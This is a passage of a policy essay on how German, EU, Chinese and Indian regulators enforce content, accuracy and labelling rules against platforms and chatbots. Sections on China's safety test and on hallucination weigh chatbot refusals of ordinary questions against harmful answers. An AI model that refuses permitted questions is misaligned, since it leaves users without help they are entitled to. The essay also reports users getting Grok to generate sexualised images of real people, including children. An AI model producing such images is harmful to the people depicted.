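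In October 2022 the office fined the messaging service Telegram €5.125 million. OMKB's *5 Millionen Dollar Strafe gegen Telegram* quotes the office's breakdown of the fine, which was €4.25 million for not providing lawful ways to report posts and €875,000 for not naming an agent in Germany who could receive legal papers. Officials had repeatedly failed to deliver documents to the company in Dubai.

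Facebook and Telegram could both have complied, because a company can count its complaints, add a reporting button and hire an agent however well or badly it moderates posts. The office came closer to the part of the law that is hard to meet in April 2023, when it opened a case against Twitter over a pattern rather than a single mistake. A series of similar insults to one person had stayed up after complaints.

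The choice of targets was open to some political influence. The office's head told the Bundestag that the justice ministry supervised the substance of its decisions as well as their legality. Before the fine, ministers had publicly criticised Telegram, and the interior minister had talked of shutting it down as a last resort. But Telegram clearly broke the rules by having neither a reporting channel nor an agent, and a politically neutral office could easily have chosen the same target.

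### Risk reduction under the Digital Services Act

The DSA keeps a duty to deal with complaints about illegal posts promptly and carefully. It mainly adds process duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year they must assess "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content, and they must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. They must also assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these duties and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

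These duties are easier to meet than perfect removal, because a platform can host some illegal posts without breaching them. A platform can still breach them even if it does not host an unusual number of illegal posts. The law does not state how much risk may remain after a reasonable effort, so the Commission has a lot of discretion.

The European Commission's case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, shows how the Commission uses this discretion. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), dated December 3, alleges that millions of scam advertisements were viewed billions of times in the EU. It faults Meta for not studying scammers' known tactics and for detecting fake accounts poorly. The Commission wants Meta to verify advertisers, make bulk reporting easier, train its reviewers and exchange warnings with banks.

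Each of these steps is feasible, and Meta had identified the problem in four annual risk reports, so it can hardly claim to be surprised. But the Commission does not say what level of scam advertising would count as success. Meta could adopt the whole list and still face an argument about whether its measures were "effective". The Commission also gave Meta this detailed view more than two and a half years after opening the case.

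Procedural rules partly limit the Commission's discretion. The findings are preliminary, and Meta can inspect the file, reply in writing and challenge any final decision in court. The Commission can also help define what counts as success during enforcement. After fining the online marketplace Temu €200 million, it accepted a plan for Temu to use "reliable metrics" to test whether its measures reduce the risk of illegal content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026).

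Some critics want firmer duties. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography (fake sexual images, usually made with AI). They found manipulated images of eight of them, all women, online at the time. The other 42 had weaker links, such as an old search result or a page that paired their biography with an image-making tool.

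The paper criticizes EU law for acting only after the harm, relying on victims to report it, and placing its strongest duties on the largest platforms, although most of the material is on small sites, often offshore. It contrasts this with American and British rules that require removal of such images within 48 hours. The focus on size is also a form of selection, since the DSA exempts many of the worst sites from its strongest duties before any official chooses a case.

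### The fine against X

On December 5, 2025 the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network and the former Twitter, €120 million. It was the first fine under the DSA. The European Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) gives three grounds:

1. X sold the blue tick for "verified" accounts to anyone who paid, which misled users about who was behind an account.
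2. Its public archive of advertisements was not transparent enough.
3. It did not give researchers the access to public data that the law requires.

None of these breaches involved failing to remove posts, and X could have avoided all of them with ordinary engineering and a different sales policy.

Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee nevertheless called the Commission's actions "a pretext" and its fines disproportionate "because X permits free debate", in a January 2026 post quoted in Brussels Signal's *US Republicans slam EC and censorious online law after X fine* (2026). Their best evidence is a letter that Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the DSA, sent to Musk in August 2024, shortly before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X. Breton reminded Musk of the platform's duties and mentioned the open investigations. The House Judiciary Committee (2025) cited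 the letter in a report that describes the DSA as a censorship law. The Commission distanced itself from the letter at the time, and Breton resigned a month later, but an official with enforcement powers had linked those powers to a political interview.

X challenged the fine in the EU's General Court in February 2026. It alleges that the Commission violated its rights of defence and showed "prosecutorial bias", according to GB News' *Elon Musk's X takes EU to court over £105m censorship fine*. In September the US Justice Department applied to support the challenge. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) quotes a department official who accused the Commission of trying to reach American companies outside its jurisdiction. A spokesperson replied that the Commission enforces the law "objectively, transparently and with a solid case".

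The Commission's treatment of TikTok is a partial check on whether it enforced the rules selectively against X. On the day it fined X, the Commission closed a case about TikTok's advertising archive without a fine because TikTok made binding promises to fix the archive, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. TikTok got up to 12 months to do so, and an investigation into its data access for researchers stayed open. An enforcer may reasonably go easier on a company that agrees to repair the fault, and X was contesting the charges, though X's supporters can call the difference favouritism.

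The Commission has since imposed larger fines on Chinese-founded marketplaces. Besides Temu's €200 million fine, it fined AliExpress €550 million in July 2026 over counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products, according to *AliExpress fine* (Stan, 2026). These fines count against the idea that the Commission goes only after American companies, but they don't show that it was neutral towards X, because the breaches were different.

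The remedy is stronger evidence against the charge of pretext, because X could cure the breaches without changing which opinions it allowed. X had 60 working days to propose a fix for the blue tick and 90 to repair the archive and researchers' access, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's proposals, as Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reported. X's court challenge was still pending in the autumn.

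The Commission is still a political body, and it also negotiates trade with Washington, so it may have reasons to be lenient with an American company as well as reasons to be harsh.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users got Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, to undress real people in photographs, including children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate extrapolated from a sample.

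The European Commission opened a formal inquiry into X on January 26, 2026. The inquiry covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok, and whether it submitted the special risk report due before launch, according to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X* reports that an official told reporters X's first fixes had not convinced the Commission.

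The inquiry was still undecided in early December. On September 30, 119 members of the European Parliament had written to the Commission's leaders to ask for stronger enforcement and a quick investigation of Grok. Vergnolle sees the inquiry as a test of whether the Commission will enforce the law under American pressure, in a case where the content is most clearly illegal. A separate EU ban on AI tools that undress people also took effect in early December, and Vergnolle questions the value of new bans when existing ones are not enforced.

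X seems most legally exposed over its paperwork. Vergnolle found that none of its three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". X could have written a fuller assessment, no matter how hard it is to stop every abusive prompt. If the Commission also finds that X's safeguards were not "effective", it will have to judge how many failures a reasonable platform may have.

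## What chatbots may say in China and India

European law treats Facebook or X mainly as a host for other people's posts. A chatbot's provider has a weaker claim to that treatment, because its own software writes the text. In April 2023 China's internet regulator proposed holding providers responsible for the truth of everything their chatbots produced. In March 2024 India's government told large platforms to get permission before offering "unreliable" AI models. Both demands, read literally, covered every chatbot, and both governments soon softened them. China replaced part of its demand with a test that has a pass mark, while India still relied on the threat of removing a platform's legal immunity.

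### From true answers to effective measures

China published its draft rules on generative AI on April 11, 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. Article 4 of *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), as translated by Stanford University's DigiChina project, would have required generated content to be "true and accurate". The draft also required providers to take measures against false information, but taking them would not have excused a false answer. No company could have met the accuracy requirement, since every language model sometimes gets facts wrong.

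Other articles were nearly as strict. Providers had to be able to ensure the accuracy and objectivity of their training data, which for a large model can mean billions of web pages. When a forbidden answer came to light, they had three months to prevent the model from generating it again, through retraining or similar methods. Retraining can make a bad answer rarer, but a user who words the question differently may still get it. Companies that let others build on their models also counted as producers of the models' output. If no other law set a penalty, a provider that refused to correct a fault, or whose violation was serious, faced a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) and suspension, which a large company would have feared far more.

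The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), took comments until May 10. Sun and Zeng's *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* describes some of the objections that companies and lawyers made public. The final rules, called the Interim Measures, took effect on August 15, 2023. According to the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), providers must now "employ effective measures," based on the type of service, to make what their services generate more accurate and reliable. The duty on training data changed in the same way. The final rules also replaced the three-month deadline with a duty to act promptly and dropped the fine, although providers can still be fined under other laws. The rules don't cover systems that a company or university doesn't offer to the public.

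On accuracy, then, an absolute duty became a process duty, and a careful provider can comply even though its chatbot makes mistakes.

The ban on certain content stayed absolute. It covers incitement to subvert the state, harm to "the nation's image", threats to social stability, obscenity, "fake and harmful information", and anything else that laws and regulations prohibit. Providers are still responsible for the content as its producers.

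### A test with a pass mark

A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the authorities. The Interim Measures did not specify what the assessment should contain. According to SESEC, a European standards project in China, the technical document TC260-003 supplied those details in February 2024. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. GB/T standards are formally voluntary, but this one states that it supports the filing process.

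The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has translated both, the first as CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) and the second as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). They share these numbers:

| What the test measures | Size of question bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of 31 listed risks | at least 2,000 | at least 1,000 | at least 90% |
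| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | at least 500 | at least 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Refusal of questions the model should answer | at least 500 | at least 300 | at most 5% refused |

The 31 risks include the political offences in the Interim Measures, nine kinds of discrimination, commercial wrongs such as leaking trade secrets, and violations of personal rights such as privacy. Providers build the question banks themselves and should update them at least once a month. They must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords.

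The limit on refusals stops a chatbot from getting a perfect safety score by refusing to discuss anything. In a sample of 300 questions that it should answer, the model may refuse at most 15. The questions include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a provider can't simply block every political subject. Unlike Germany's NetzDG, the Chinese test penalises too much caution as well as too little.

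Companies can pass this test, and some of them helped to write it. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek are listed among the drafters of the 2025 standard. They had an interest in setting a pass mark they could reach, but perhaps less interest in limiting the paperwork for small competitors.

The pass mark applies to the overall score, so a model can pass despite getting every question on one subject wrong. The standard requires the bank of 2,000 questions to include at least 50 on each political or discrimination risk. If a provider includes exactly 50 on separatism, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them, and a model that gets all 25 wrong and everything else right scores 97.5%. The refusal test doesn't necessarily catch the problem either. If 20 of its 500 questions concern separatism, a sample of 300 will contain about 12, and a model that answers all 12 but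 refuses the other 288 still passes, with a refusal rate of 96%. The CAC seems unlikely to tolerate such a chatbot, which is a reason to doubt that test results alone decide the outcome.

The scores also depend on who marks the answers. One examiner may think a blunt answer about a famine harms the national image, while another may consider it ordinary history. A model near 90% could fail with the first examiner and pass with the second.

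### How a model can pass and still break the law every day

Suppose a chatbot scores 94%, comfortably above the pass mark, and gives 20 million answers a day. Most people ask about homework or recipes, so assume that only one question in 1,000 resembles those in the test, and that the model fails on these as often as it did in the test:

20,000,000 × (1 ÷ 1,000) × 6% = 1,200 banned answers a day

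The score is based on the model's raw output, before any filter. If the provider adds a filter that catches 90% of the banned answers, 120 still reach users each day, or about 44,000 a year. A competitor with the same traffic and filter but a score of 98% would let through 40 a day. Both companies have passed the standard, yet they break the content ban every day. To get down to one banned answer a day, a provider with the same traffic and filter would need a score of 99.95%.

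A threshold standard fully fixes an unmeetable rule only if it also protects firms from punishment for the failures it permits. The Interim Measures do not give providers that protection. Meeting the 90% threshold helps a service get onto the market, but the absolute ban then applies to every answer it gives.

The rules give a cooperative company a reasonable chance to fix a fault before anything worse happens. A provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Where other laws set no penalty, officials can warn the provider, publicly criticise it or order it to correct the fault. They may suspend the service only if the provider refuses or the case is serious. But officials decide what is serious, and other laws carry their own penalties.

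### Filing decisions and enforcement campaigns

The Cyberspace Administration of China's regular public notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), reports that 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing by October 31, 2026, and another 955 apps or functions built on filed models had completed a simpler local registration. Of these, 133 filings and 224 registrations were new in September and October. Apple's AI service extended its filing to tablets and laptops in November, according to a headline on the page of Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

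So many approvals make it implausible that the regulator demands perfection, but they don't show how it treats borderline applicants. The Interim Measures describe filing as a formality and include no grounds for refusal or deadline for a decision. Under the 2024 document, a provider that missed some requirements could report that it had "partially met" them and explain how it planned to improve, but the document doesn't state whether this was enough. An official could use that flexibility to help a promising start-up or hold back a company that had fallen out of favour. CSET's translators also doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard, because Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

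After filing, services face periodic enforcement campaigns. The CAC began one against the misuse of AI in April 2026. In the first phase, officials acted against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and AI agents, removed over six million items of content and took down nine open-source datasets, according to *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), a report carried by the state news agency Xinhua. In the second phase, they dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps, over 49,000 accounts and 5.61 million items, Xinhua reported that September in *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

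Some of the targets were avoidable faults, such as failing to complete a filing or to label AI-generated pictures. The first phase also targeted weak safety and filtering, which left every provider exposed to some degree, because no filter catches everything. The published totals don't separate the two kinds of failure, so they can't show how many companies got into trouble for something nobody could have prevented.

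Enforcement methods varied by place. Beijing told platforms to upgrade their review systems, and Shanghai pushed them to audit themselves. Guangdong combined technical patrols with on-site supervision and formal talks in which officials reprimand a company. Two providers with the same fault might therefore have been treated quite differently.

The published reports praise large companies for tightening reviews at their chatbot services, including ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot. The examples of punishment include accounts that impersonated public figures and sites whose AI agents produced sexual material. This pattern is consistent with a regulator that pursues the worst cases first. It would also fit one that gives well-connected companies time to fix their faults but takes down obscure services. To distinguish between these explanations, an outsider would need error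 rates for the services that the CAC left alone, which the reports don't include.

In the Interim Measures, China's government says it aims to protect national security and the public interest while taking a "tolerant and cautious" attitude to the technology. The second phase of the campaign also covered impersonation and harm to minors, which few governments would ignore. CSET notes that other countries recognise many of the risks in the 2024 document, but that some, such as those concerning questions about China's political system and history, are specific to a tightly censored internet. Rules against this second group of risks can make an accurate answer illegal, so a more truthful model wouldn't necessarily comply better.

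### Permission for unreliable models in India

India had no comparable test when it began to address chatbots. Its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) relied on existing rules for online platforms, the IT Rules of 2021. In a 2024 reply to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, the government described a zero-tolerance policy aimed at "100% compliance". This target concerned platforms' terms of use and their warnings to users about prohibited content. It was less alarming than it sounds because a company can rewrite its terms.

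Later that month a journalist asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described Modi's policies that way. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state for IT, said on X that the answer violated the IT Rules and the criminal law. According to the Internet Governance Project (2024), the ministry's advisory of March 1, 2024 followed this exchange and was part of closer scrutiny of foreign technology companies before the national election.

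In its advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), MeitY complained that platforms were neglecting their duties. LatestLY quotes the most contested clause, which allowed the use of "under-testing / unreliable" AI models only with the "explicit permission of the Government of India". Sinha (2024), a technology policy researcher who called the advisory a "rushed foray" into AI regulation, writes that platforms also had to ensure that their systems permitted no bias or discrimination and did not threaten the integrity of elections. Platforms had to label models as fallible and AI-generated content as artificial. The ministry warned of penal consequences for companies that disobeyed.

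No developer can promise a model without any bias, or even get everyone to agree on what that would mean. The permission clause applied to unreliable models, but every large language model is unreliable to some extent, and the advisory gave no error rate above which a company had to apply. Read literally, the clause covered every chatbot, though in practice the ministry would have decided which ones needed permission.

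Within days, the Indian government began choosing whom the rule covered. Chandrasekhar announced that large platforms needed permission and start-ups did not, a distinction that the law firm Fox Mandal also reported. This is sensible in one respect, since a false answer about an election does more damage on a service with hundreds of millions of users. But a start-up's model may well make more mistakes, so the exemption was not based on the fault the advisory was meant to address. It also rested on a minister's statement, which the next minister could withdraw. Chandrasekhar defended the permission procedure as a kind of insurance for companies, because users could otherwise sue them over untested products.

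Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI search company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India" (IPRMENTLAW, 2024). On March 15 the ministry replaced it with a version that no longer required platforms to get permission or submit a compliance report, according to Inc42 (2024), but the ministry still wanted unreliable models labelled and expected platforms to comply at once. The new version went to eight services: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google and YouTube (for Gemini), Twitter, Snap, Microsoft and LinkedIn (for OpenAI), and the social network ShareChat, the only Indian company among them. The same eight had received the earlier version, according to Business Today (2024), which lists them.

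*India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024) cites the reversal as evidence that the government is flexible. The reversal did limit the harm, and two weeks is fast for any ministry. But a company that planned to launch a model in those two weeks still had to guess whether it needed permission and on what grounds the government might grant it.

### Immunity as a lever

Advisories are not binding under Indian law, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP points out. But section 79 of the Information Technology Act of 2000 gave companies reason to take this one seriously.

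Section 79 is a safe harbour, which protects intermediaries from liability if they meet stated conditions. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* describes an intermediary as anyone who receives, stores or sends information on behalf of another person. If a user posts a libel on YouTube, the victim generally can't hold YouTube liable for it. In return, the platform must exercise due diligence, follow government guidelines and promptly remove unlawful material once a court or the government has notified it. Under the IT Rules, an intermediary that breaks the rules loses this immunity and becomes liable under whatever law applies to the content.

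A fine has a maximum, but the consequences of losing immunity depend on what millions of users have posted and on who decides to sue or prosecute, so they may bear no relation to the original lapse. Suppose a platform receives 10,000 removal orders in a year and misses the deadline on one. If a court withdraws immunity only for that post, the company faces one claim. If the court takes the failure as proof of poor diligence in general, the company may have to answer for a great many posts. Its lawyers can't rule out the second outcome, and even a small chance of it may lead the company to obey a letter that isn't legally binding.

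India's government has used the threat of lost immunity over matters that had little to do with individual posts. In 2021 it told the Delhi High Court that Twitter had lost its immunity by not appointing the local officers that the new IT Rules required. Twitter had in fact broken the rules, but it could fix that. It appointed the officers, and within weeks the government told the court that the company was complying. In January 2026 the IT ministry gave X, formerly Twitter, 72 hours to report what it had done about obscene images made with Grok, and again mentioned the immunity. Stopping every such image is much harder than appointing a compliance officer.

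Section 79 may not cover a chatbot's answers at all, because it protects companies that carry other people's information, and a chatbot composes its own answers. A company that offers only a chatbot might therefore have no immunity to lose. The threat is most useful against companies such as Google and X, which run a chatbot alongside a platform full of users' posts.

There is a fair case for attaching conditions to immunity, since it is a privilege most businesses don't have, and a foreign platform with unconditional immunity would have less reason to answer official letters. A court, not the ministry, makes the final decision on whether immunity applies in a given case. But to get that decision, a platform must go through the lawsuit that immunity was supposed to spare it.

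### Labels and a three-hour deadline

India added firmer duties to the IT Rules through amendments that the ministry published on February 10, 2026, and that took effect on February 20 (Bar and Bench, 2026). Ten days is little time to change how a large platform works, and Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas' *Synthetic Information Related Amendments to Intermediary Guidelines* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, called the timeline "aggressive". The ministry then had to correct the text. MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026), dated February 26, added references to the criminal code where the rules had cited only the code of criminal procedure.

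The new labelling duties cover "synthetically generated information", which the rules define as artificially made or altered audio, images and video that seem real. The 2024 advisory also covered text. A chatbot's written answers now need no label under these duties, though they can still be unlawful for other reasons. Services that create synthetic media must label it visibly and, as far as technically feasible, embed data about its origin. Because of the feasibility clause, a company doesn't automatically break the rule when someone strips the data out.

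The amendments also give platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an official notice, according to Outlook Business's *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content* (2026). This deadline is easier to meet than it might seem because a court or government body has already identified the post, whereas the German law required networks to judge legality themselves.

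The difficulty comes when many notices arrive together. Suppose a platform has 15 reviewers who can each examine two posts an hour. If a riot produces 360 notices at once, the team needs 12 hours to review them, which was well within the old deadline. To finish in three hours, the platform would need 60 reviewers. It could instead remove every listed post without examining it, which takes almost no work and preserves its immunity. The platform can therefore obey the rule, but the easiest way is to stop checking whether the government is right.

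The platforms must also detect and block unlawful synthetic content, as Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* explains. This duty is closer to a rule no platform can fully meet, since no detector finds every deepfake. Whether platforms can comply depends largely on whether officials and courts accept reasonable technical measures or treat each missed video as a lapse in diligence.

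The government had good reason to act. Its December 2023 advisory had already addressed deepfakes, and *Regulating synthetically generated information* (Narula and Bajaj) links the new rules to a rise in scams that use synthetic media. A fake video of a relative asking for money can do harm well within 36 hours. But the shorter deadline also applies to unlawful content that wasn't produced by AI, including political posts. The government can choose which posts to flag and then argue in court that a platform that responded late has lost its immunity.

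## False statements and watermarks under EU law

China's internet regulator dropped its requirement for true answers within months. The European Union has had a narrower requirement since 2018 under its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Companies must keep personal data accurate, and a chatbot that answers a question about a named person is processing personal data. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more lenient about another difficult task. Companies must mark AI-generated text, sound and pictures so that software can recognise them, but the marks have to be robust only as far as is technically feasible.

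### Why chatbots state falsehoods

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai of OpenAI and colleagues, traces false statements to two stages of a model's development. In the first, the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of examples. The paper shows that this training would cause errors even if every example were true.

A model can learn facts that follow a pattern, such as the rules of spelling, from other cases, but a birthday follows no pattern. The team asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

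The proof compares writing with judging. If a model wrote only true statements, one could use it as a lie detector by checking how likely it considered a given statement. Writing without errors is therefore at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. For a test in which half the statements are true, the two error rates are related roughly like this (the exact version subtracts two correction terms, which are often small):

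share of false statements written ≥ 2 × share of statements misjudged

A model that has never seen someone's birthday can't tell the right date from the wrong ones. The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text helps estimate how many are missing, because a large share of one-off facts suggests that many others never appear at all. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

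Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers compare models largely by tests that reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated level, t, and deducting points for each wrong answer:

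penalty = t ÷ (1 − t)

At t = 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. If a model is 30% sure of its answer, the expected score for guessing is 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so it does better to abstain.

Hallucination is therefore avoidable in a narrow sense. A program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would never do it. OpenAI gave a more practical example in September 2025, with results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of hard factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5 Thinking Mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. It made about a third as many errors and gave almost as many right answers, but it still answered a quarter of the questions falsely. (Everyday questions are mostly easier.)

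A company can therefore nearly always get closer to obeying a rule against falsehoods by making its chatbot refuse more questions. To eliminate falsehoods entirely, it would have to make the chatbot refuse so many questions that few people would use it.

### The accuracy rule in the GDPR

Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. It also requires companies to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct without delay any data that is inaccurate given the purposes for which they process it. Read alone, the first requirement is an absolute duty that no general chatbot meets. Read with the second, it is closer to a duty to make reasonable efforts, but the text doesn't mention technical limits, so an authority has to decide how much weight to give them. The rule covers only statements about people, so a chatbot that gives the wrong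 melting point for lead doesn't breach it.

The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has used the rule against OpenAI twice. *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) announced the group's first complaint, which went to the Austrian authority. ChatGPT had given the wrong date of birth for a public figure whom noyb didn't name, but whom Fortune (2024) identified as Max Schrems, the group's founder. OpenAI told Schrems that it couldn't prevent the error. According to noyb, the company could block answers about him only by blocking all of them.

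In the second and far more serious case, a Norwegian man with no public role asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and tried to murder a third, and had received a 21-year prison sentence. According to the complaint (noyb, 2025), nobody had ever accused him of a crime. The invented story included his real home town and the right number of sons, which made it more believable. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model, and suggested a fine. noyb acknowledged that a newer version of ChatGPT, which searches the web, might be less likely to repeat the story.

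The complaint accuses OpenAI of failing to take every reasonable step, which implies that a company could do enough to comply. But the complaint also treats OpenAI's standard warning about errors as an admission that its model "cannot comply with the principle of accuracy". By that reasoning, no developer of a general chatbot can comply, since they all have reason to give the same warning.

A joint task force of Europe's data protection authorities published preliminary views on ChatGPT in May 2024. William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a law firm's summary, reports that the task force accepted that OpenAI's purpose was to train a model, not to provide accurate information. Users may still take the answers for facts, so OpenAI must warn them that some are biased or made up. But the task force considered such warnings "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according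 to Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards*. The task force also wrote that companies could not excuse breaches of the GDPR by citing technical impossibility, but it did not specify an acceptable error rate.

OpenAI has a partial remedy. It told the Italian authority that when someone reports an error, it first tries to correct the model through further training. If that fails, it uses a filter to stop ChatGPT from giving out the person's information. That may be a good result for a private person, but it suits a politician or campaigner less well because the filter also removes true answers. The filter may also affect other people with the same name.

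### Italy's €15 million fine

The Italian authority, known as the Garante, went further than any other. It began investigating after a software fault on March 20, 2023 showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. On March 30 it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. In April it suspended the ban, subject to nine conditions. One required OpenAI to let people have false information about themselves corrected or, if that was technically impossible, have their data erased.

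The final decision, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), imposed a fine of €15 million, about 1.6% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023. Newspapers and lawyers often discussed it alongside ChatGPT's falsehoods, but the Garante imposed no part of the fine for them:

| Charge | Fine | Could OpenAI have complied? |
|---|---|---|
| No proof that it had chosen a legal basis for training before it began, poor privacy notices, no age checks | €9 million | Largely |
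| Failure to report the March 2023 data leak to the Garante | €320,000 | Yes |
| Failure to run the public information campaign that the Garante had ordered | €5.68 million | Yes |
| False statements about people | None | Not fully |

OpenAI could have written better notices and reported the leak to the Garante as well as to the Irish regulator. Age checks are harder, because no method is certain. But the Garante wanted a reasonable effort with the available technology, and before its intervention OpenAI had not checked ages at all.

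OpenAI replied that nobody can make a language model 100% accurate and that it had warned users of this since the launch. It also cited a November 2023 study in which its models had the lowest hallucination rate among the leading services. If the study was right, the company under the most pressure was also the most accurate. The Garante had reasons other than accuracy to start with ChatGPT, which had 1.8 million monthly users in Italy by March 2023 and had drawn attention because of the leak.

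The Garante never ruled on the accuracy charge. It classed the falsehoods as a continuing violation and passed that part of the case to Ireland, where OpenAI had gained recognition of its European base in February 2024. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. The Garante kept the other charges because it considered those violations to have ended before the Irish base existed.

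On March 18, 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's ordinary court, annulled the whole decision. It ruled that the Garante should have handed over the entire case once OpenAI had a recognised base in Ireland, because the Garante had not yet reached a final decision. The court found that the distinction between complete and continuing violations had no legal basis and would force judges to examine the merits of a case to decide which authority could hear it. The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the rules.

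The ruling may have left no authority able to punish some early conduct. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article critical of the judgment, doubts that Ireland can punish violations that ended before OpenAI had a base there. It warns that DeepSeek, which a dozen European authorities are investigating, could set up an EU office shortly before a decision and stop all the cases at once. The court's approach does give a company one regulator instead of many, and several other authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Dublin. But it also lets a company influence which authority will judge it. In its Norwegian complaint, noyb suggested that OpenAI had opened a token office to benefit from Irish "protection by inaction".

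The Norwegian case has also gone to the Irish regulator, where it was still pending about 20 months after the complaint, according to noyb's case page. Ireland's eventual interpretation of "every reasonable step" will therefore matter much more than Italy's.

Regulators pressed other companies over different duties. In 2025, the Garante fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million over its legal basis, privacy notice and lack of age checks. At the start of that year, it also restricted the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek (Garante, 2026). Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) attributes that action to DeepSeek's failure to engage with the GDPR, which the companies could have fixed without making the model more truthful. In 2024, the Irish regulator got Meta to pause training AI on Facebook and Instagram posts and went to court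 to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' posts.

The same overview lists investigations of ChatGPT in Spain, Poland, France and Germany, some prompted by complaints about false personal details. By March 2026 none had led to a final decision about the launch period. The overview mentions no accuracy case against another chatbot provider, although their models also produce false statements. Complaints and publicity brought most of the cases to the authorities, so the difference doesn't show favouritism. But no authority has defined the accuracy charge or dropped it, so every provider remains exposed to it.

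The GDPR changed ChatGPT even though no fine survived. Within weeks of the Italian ban, OpenAI took steps that a company could readily take: it published a fuller privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training and asked users their age.

### From error-free data to the best possible data

The EU could have written another impossible accuracy rule into the AI Act. Article 10(3) covers the data that developers use to build high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have required this data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". No large data set is free of errors. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong.

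Under the final law, developers must judge their data by the system's purpose. It has to be representative enough, but they need to remove errors and fill gaps only "to the best extent possible". A developer can now comply with an imperfect data set, but someone has to decide when to stop looking for mistakes. Suppose a set of a million records has 30,000 errors, and each review costs €100,000 and catches 90% of those that remain:

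| Review | Errors removed | Errors left | Cost per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 27,000 | 3,000 | about €4 |
| Second | 2,700 | 300 | €37 |
| Third | 270 | 30 | €370 |

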